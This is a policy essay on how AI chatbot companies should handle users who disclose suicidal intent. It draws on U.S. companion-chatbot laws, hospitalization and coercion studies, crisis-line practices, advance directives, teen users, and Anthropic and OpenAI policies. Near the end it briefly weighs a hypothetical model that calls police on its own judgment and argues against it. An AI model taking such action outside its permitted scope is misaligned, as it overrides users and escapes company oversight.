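California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, and its definition is broad enough that it may cover general-purpose chatbots. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

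New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to a crisis service. Companies must also regularly remind users that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Lawmakers in other states have since taken up similar bills, so a company's duties can depend on where the user lives.

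As enacted, neither law requires a company to tell a relative, a clinician or the police. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A company that shows Owen the same crisis line number on sixty nights will report sixty referrals, whether or not he calls.

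## How far should the user's own wishes be respected?

Suppose that shortly after losing his job, Owen tells the AI he means to kill himself tonight and doesn't want anyone told. If the company respects his wish, he may die when someone could have stopped him. If it sends the police, they may save his life, but he may also be frightened, hospitalized without his consent and less willing to disclose such thoughts again. Other users who hear about it may also stop disclosing theirs.

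How much harm that silence does depends on how much good the conversations do. Suppose a chatbot's ordinary support prevents 20 deaths a year, and sending help to people who refuse it would prevent 10 more. If more than a third of the people the chatbot would have helped stop disclosing, the policy leads to more deaths than it prevents. If ordinary support prevents 90 deaths instead, that threshold falls to a tenth. No trial has shown that a chatbot prevents any deaths, so the real threshold is unknown.

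The evidence on forced help comes mostly from hospitals. It is discouraging for borderline cases, but more favourable to admitting someone who has just attempted suicide.

### Forced admission in borderline cases

Doctors tend to admit the patients they think are in most danger, so admitted patients may do worse than those sent home, even if the hospital helped them. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) avoided this problem by using the fact that which doctor a patient sees is a matter of chance.

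In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, an emergency doctor can have someone held in hospital for up to five days. Doctors near the strict end of the range hold 93% of the people they evaluate, and those near the lenient end hold 64%. Patients generally see whichever doctor is free next, so the two groups of patients should otherwise be alike. If the strict doctors' patients do worse, being held in hospital is the likely reason.

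The method measures the effect only on people whom some doctors would admit and others would release, about 43% of the 16,630 cases. Without admission, 1.1% of this group would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Admission raised that by 1.0 percentage point and raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

Admission disrupted people's lives, which might explain the rise in deaths. Earnings fell by $1,128, about 19%, in the following quarter, and more people moved into homeless shelters. But lost pay probably isn't the whole explanation, because deaths also rose among people held for no more than five days, whose earnings showed no clear fall.

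The findings are preliminary, and some of the overdoses may have been accidents. The county admits 78% of the people its doctors evaluate. A place that admits fewer would have different borderline cases, and Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that those patients might benefit from admission. They also excluded anyone doctors had evaluated before, because hospitals try to give returning patients the same doctor. This leaves out people with repeated crises, who are probably most like persistent disclosers.

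### Whom does hospital help?

*Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024) analysed 196,610 visits by American veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. Over the next year, the risk of an attempt was 11.9% with hospital admission and 12.0% without it.

The effect varied widely around that average. Among people who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission was associated with a risk of another attempt 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on diagnosis, or about one fewer person attempting suicide for every 10 to 15 admitted. For people who had only suicidal thoughts, or whose attempt was two to seven days old, admission mostly made no difference. The researchers estimated that admission lowered the risk for 28% of patients and raised it for 24%.

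The study adjusted for information in patients' health records, but couldn't adjust for what doctors noticed and didn't write down. HMP Global Learning Network's *Hospitalization following suicide attempt may benefit some* lists this kind of bias among the study's limitations. If doctors admitted people who looked worse than their records suggested, hospitalization did more good than the figures show. The study also compared admission with no admission, not forced with voluntary admission.

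An attempt in the past day is therefore a much better reason to press for hospitalization than months of suicidal thoughts. Speaking of Suicide's *Involuntary Hospitalization* (2013), a post for therapists, similarly warns that persistent suicidal thoughts alone don't amount to the imminent risk that many American states require for a forced admission.

### The weeks after discharge

The suicide rate is very high just after people leave a psychiatric hospital. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, a Swedish study, cites a pooled rate of about 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week, falling to 494 one to five years after discharge. A person-year is one person followed for one year, so the first figure means about 57 deaths that week among 100,000 people.

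These rates would be high even if hospital did some good, because hospitals admit people who are already at high risk. Some psychiatrists take the rates as a sign that hospital does harm. In *Beyond risk*, Greiner, Huber and colleagues (2025) doubt that admission prevents suicide, yet they accept that the rates alone don't prove harm. Patients also lose their daily structure and familiar staff when they go home, often before any other care has started.

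It would help to know what happens to similar people who never enter a psychiatric ward. Wang, Swaraj and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings* pooled studies of people who left emergency departments or general wards after suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their suicide rate was 483 per 100,000 person-years, over an average follow-up of about five years. That is close to the longer-term rate after psychiatric care, but the two groups differ in too many ways for the similarity to mean much.

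Less coercive care isn't automatically safer. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) describes English research in which the suicide rate was higher among patients of home treatment teams than among inpatients. The researchers concluded that home treatment may not suit some vulnerable people.

The risk continues after an ambulance arrives, whatever causes the deaths after discharge. If a company sends Owen an ambulance and then suspends his account, he could come home a week later and no longer have access to the chatbot he confided in.

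### Feeling forced

The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed 905 American psychiatric inpatients for a year after discharge. Two-thirds had felt coerced into hospital, and 19% of all patients attempted suicide during the year. After the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike, the odds of an attempt were 29% higher among those who had felt coerced (interval 8% to 54%). If 17% of the others attempted suicide, about 21% of those who felt coerced would have done so. But weighting can adjust only for what researchers have measured, and people who are already more hopeless or mistrustful may also be more likely to feel coerced.

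People can feel forced into treatment even without a legal order. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* describes a "coercive shadow", in which patients agree because they fear what will happen if they refuse. A chatbot would do something similar if it told Owen that it would have to contact someone unless he rang a crisis line. He might then ring only to make the threat go away.

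*Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment* found no link between feeling coerced and later use of treatment among 825 patients. Coercion may therefore damage people's willingness to accept care less than critics fear. But people who attend appointments may still not tell the truth there.

### Does fear of rescue keep people quiet?

Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all forced hospital admission, and some expected to be admitted even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. Many Koko users also gave fear of the police as a reason for avoiding crisis services.

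Everyone in both groups was already holding back, so neither finding shows how many more people would disclose under a different rule. Still, the findings make it hard to believe that the rule has no effect on disclosure. A chatbot could ease some of the fear by explaining its rules before a crisis.

There is even less evidence on non-consensual rescue, which means sending police or medical services to someone who hasn't agreed. The closest evidence is a second analysis by Emanuel and colleagues. When relatives or friends report someone in Allegheny County, an official decides whether the police may bring that person in for an evaluation. Which official takes the call is a matter of chance, and some approve 73% of requests while others approve 95%. Bringing people in made no clear difference to deaths or violent crime charges, but the estimates were very imprecise and in the direction of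 harm.

A company that changed its rule on contacting the police could check whether disclosures fell afterwards. This would be better than guessing, but crude, because news of the change might also alter who uses the product.

### What crisis lines and clinicians do

Samaritans has traditionally let callers decide for themselves whether to live or die. It keeps calls confidential, with exceptions such as when a caller can no longer make decisions or a child is at risk.

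The 988 Lifeline tells counsellors to try the least invasive option first. They can send emergency services without consent if someone is in imminent danger and can't or won't help keep themselves safe. 988 says fewer than 2% of contacts involve emergency services, and some of those callers agree to it. Gould and colleagues (2016) examined reports of 491 calls to its predecessor from people at imminent risk. Even at this level of risk, counsellors got the caller to cooperate on about three-quarters of the calls and sent help without cooperation on about a quarter.

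Trans Lifeline, a North American peer-support line run by and for transgender people, doesn't send police or ambulances to callers without their consent. It argues that its callers have particular reason to fear the police and psychiatric wards, and won't use a line that might expose them to either.

Nobody can tell from these services' results which rule saves the most lives, because people choose which line to call. Someone who fears the police may choose Trans Lifeline for that reason.

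Clinicians' duties also vary. American federal privacy law allows a clinician to warn others of a serious and imminent threat, while state law and professional standards may require action. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says they should usually accept an adult patient's refusal to let them share information, even if it leaves the patient at risk of death, provided the patient is able to make the decision and nobody else is endangered. However, mental health law in England can permit doctors to detain such a patient.

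### The case for stepping in

Suicidal crises are often short, so someone kept safe for one evening may not want to die the next day. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the thought and the attempt. An ambulance usually takes longer than that to arrive, so this finding supports making the home safer in advance at least as much as it supports rescue.

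Most people who survive also go on living. Owens and colleagues (2002) reviewed studies of people who had harmed themselves and found that around 7% had died by suicide more than nine years later. An intervention that works may therefore give someone decades of life. (The figure can't show that force is what saves people, since it covers everyone who survived, however that came about.)

The philosophical argument for overriding a user's refusal of help is that a person in crisis may not be deciding freely. Pain narrows what people can imagine, so the refusal may not reflect what the user cares about when calmer. If that is right, the company would be protecting the user's wishes by overriding the refusal. In psychiatric care, some patients later accept such a decision. When Priebe and colleagues (2009) asked patients in England about their forced admission a year later, a substantial minority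 (40%) thought it had been justified.

The argument can also become circular if wanting to die is itself treated as proof of impaired judgement, because then no suicidal person's refusal of help could ever count. English law avoids this by testing whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. A chatbot can look for signs of confusion or intoxication in what someone types, but it is poorly suited to judging the rest.

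### The case for holding back

Because nobody can predict suicide well, most forced interventions based on a prediction would be imposed on people who were not about to die. The burden is also uneven. In Allegheny County, Black people made up 28% of the people doctors evaluated but 13.5% of the population. The borderline patients in the study were more likely to be white than the other patients, so the extra deaths don't measure harm to Black patients specifically. A week's absence from work is also easier for someone with savings and an understanding employer than for someone paid by the shift.

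A company is in a worse position than a clinician to impose any of this. It has no licence to lose and no duty to see the patient afterwards, and the staff member who reviews a flag has never met the user. Persistent disclosure weakens one part of this objection, because Owen may have told a chatbot more of his thoughts than he will ever tell his doctor. But the chatbot has only what he has typed, so it can't detect whether he is drunk or whether his sister is in the next room.

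Companies also want to protect themselves from blame, a motive that has little to do with the user. Doctors sometimes admit patients for the same reason, which van Gelderen and colleagues call "secondary risk management". Greiner and colleagues likewise argue that admission often serves to manage an institution's anxiety. A chatbot company facing lawsuits over users' deaths has a strong reason to want a record showing that it called someone.

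These objections are strong when the only evidence is what someone thinks or might do. They are much weaker when someone writes that they have already hurt themselves badly and then stops making sense. In that case, nobody has to predict what the person will do, the person may be unable to choose, and even Samaritans would make an exception. Owen's situation on the Tuesday falls between these two cases. The chatbot should first try to get him to agree to a step such as calling his sister while it stays with him, because getting the caller's agreement works on most of 988's most dangerous calls.

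### Deciding while well

One possible solution is to ask people for their wishes in advance. In a psychiatric advance directive, people write down, while they are well, what should happen if they become too ill to decide, including whom to contact and which treatments they accept or refuse. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact is a very limited version of the same idea.

De Jong and colleagues (2016) pooled trials of advance statements and found 23% fewer forced admissions (confidence interval 2% to 40%). Tinland and colleagues (2022) ran a French trial with 394 people, some of whom were offered a peer worker's help in writing an advance directive. Over the following year, 27% of that group had a forced admission, compared with 40% of the others. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) found no clear effect in a large English trial of a similar plan, perhaps because many clinicians didn't take the planning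 meetings seriously.

Most participants had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another serious illness, so it is unclear how well the results apply to someone like Owen, who may never have seen a psychiatrist. The trials counted forced admissions rather than suicides, so they support advance planning as a way to reduce coercion but not to prevent deaths.

People rarely write psychiatric advance directives without help. In an American trial by Swanson and colleagues (2006), 61% of patients completed one when a trained person guided them, compared with 3% of those who only received information. A setting that users have to find in a menu will probably be used about as rarely as directives were in the second group. Almost nobody in the trial used a directive to refuse all treatment, so a company needn't fear that most users would tick "never contact anyone".

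The hard case is when a user changes his mind. In April, Owen writes, "If I ever say I have a plan, tell my sister, even if I beg you not to." In October, he says he has a plan and begs the AI not to tell her. He was calmer in April and foresaw this situation, which is a good reason to follow his earlier instruction. But he may have fallen out with his sister since then, and a company that ignored this could send his secret to someone who would use it against him.

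Owen could settle this in April by choosing whether a cancellation takes effect at once or after three days. He could also name a second person in case the first is no longer right, and the chatbot could ask him every few months whether the arrangement still suits him. The company still needs a default for people who never make a choice, and the evidence on borderline admissions favours one that seeks agreement and reserves force for people who are acting or about to act.

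### Why teenagers are different

A 14-year-old's refusal carries less legal weight than an adult's, for decent reasons. Parents are responsible for their children's safety, teenagers are still learning to control their impulses, and a settled view about one's own life takes time to form. OpenAI says in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* that it wants its models to take extra care with teenagers on self-harm, directing them to trusted offline support, and to emergency services when the risk is imminent.

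The reasoning weakens as a teenager gets older, since judgement develops gradually. English courts have accepted since 1985 that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they understand it well enough, and many American states let older teenagers have some counselling without a parent's permission. The reasoning also weakens when the parents are contributing to the teenager's distress.

Teenagers also respond to privacy much as adults do. Ford and colleagues (1997) had 562 American high-school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive matters, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. The appointment was hypothetical, but the comparison was randomised, and no randomised comparison exists for adults and chatbots.

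The hospital studies offer little guidance on young teenagers. Emanuel and colleagues excluded under-18s, and half of the visits in the study of veterans were by people aged 53 or over. A lower threshold for telling a parent seems right for a young teenager. Before telling a parent, the chatbot should still let the teenager know it is going to do so and ask whether home is safe.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

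Anthropic's constitution says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while also caring about their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. Applying this to suicide would be a mistake, because the constitution also says Claude should always point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the business using it has instructed.

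Under another of its rules, users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Owen, who is tired of the emergency message, therefore could not stop these suggestions entirely, but Claude could make them less often and less mechanically.

Anthropic's separate protocol on suicide and self-harm says Claude should encourage users to connect with trained helpers and people they trust. When a report from a user or an outsider raises a safety concern, staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't say whether staff would ever contact the police or a relative.

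OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, states that the company's goals include preventing serious harm to users and protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. These goals could conflict if calling the police would protect the company more than the user. One aim of the April 2025 version is to maximise users' autonomy where "safe and feasible".

OpenAI doesn't want a model to decide by itself when to override a user's wishes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow a chain of command instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own initiative. The Model Spec's guidance on imminent harm tells the model to offer safety advice and resources but take no action outside the conversation. This is sensible, because a model that could call the police whenever it judged someone to be in danger would make the false-alarm problem much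 worse. Decisions to override stay with OpenAI's staff and systems.

Neither company's principles settle what should happen when an adult in immediate danger refuses all help. Each company should publish a rule for that case in plain language, so that users can read it before they decide what to disclose.
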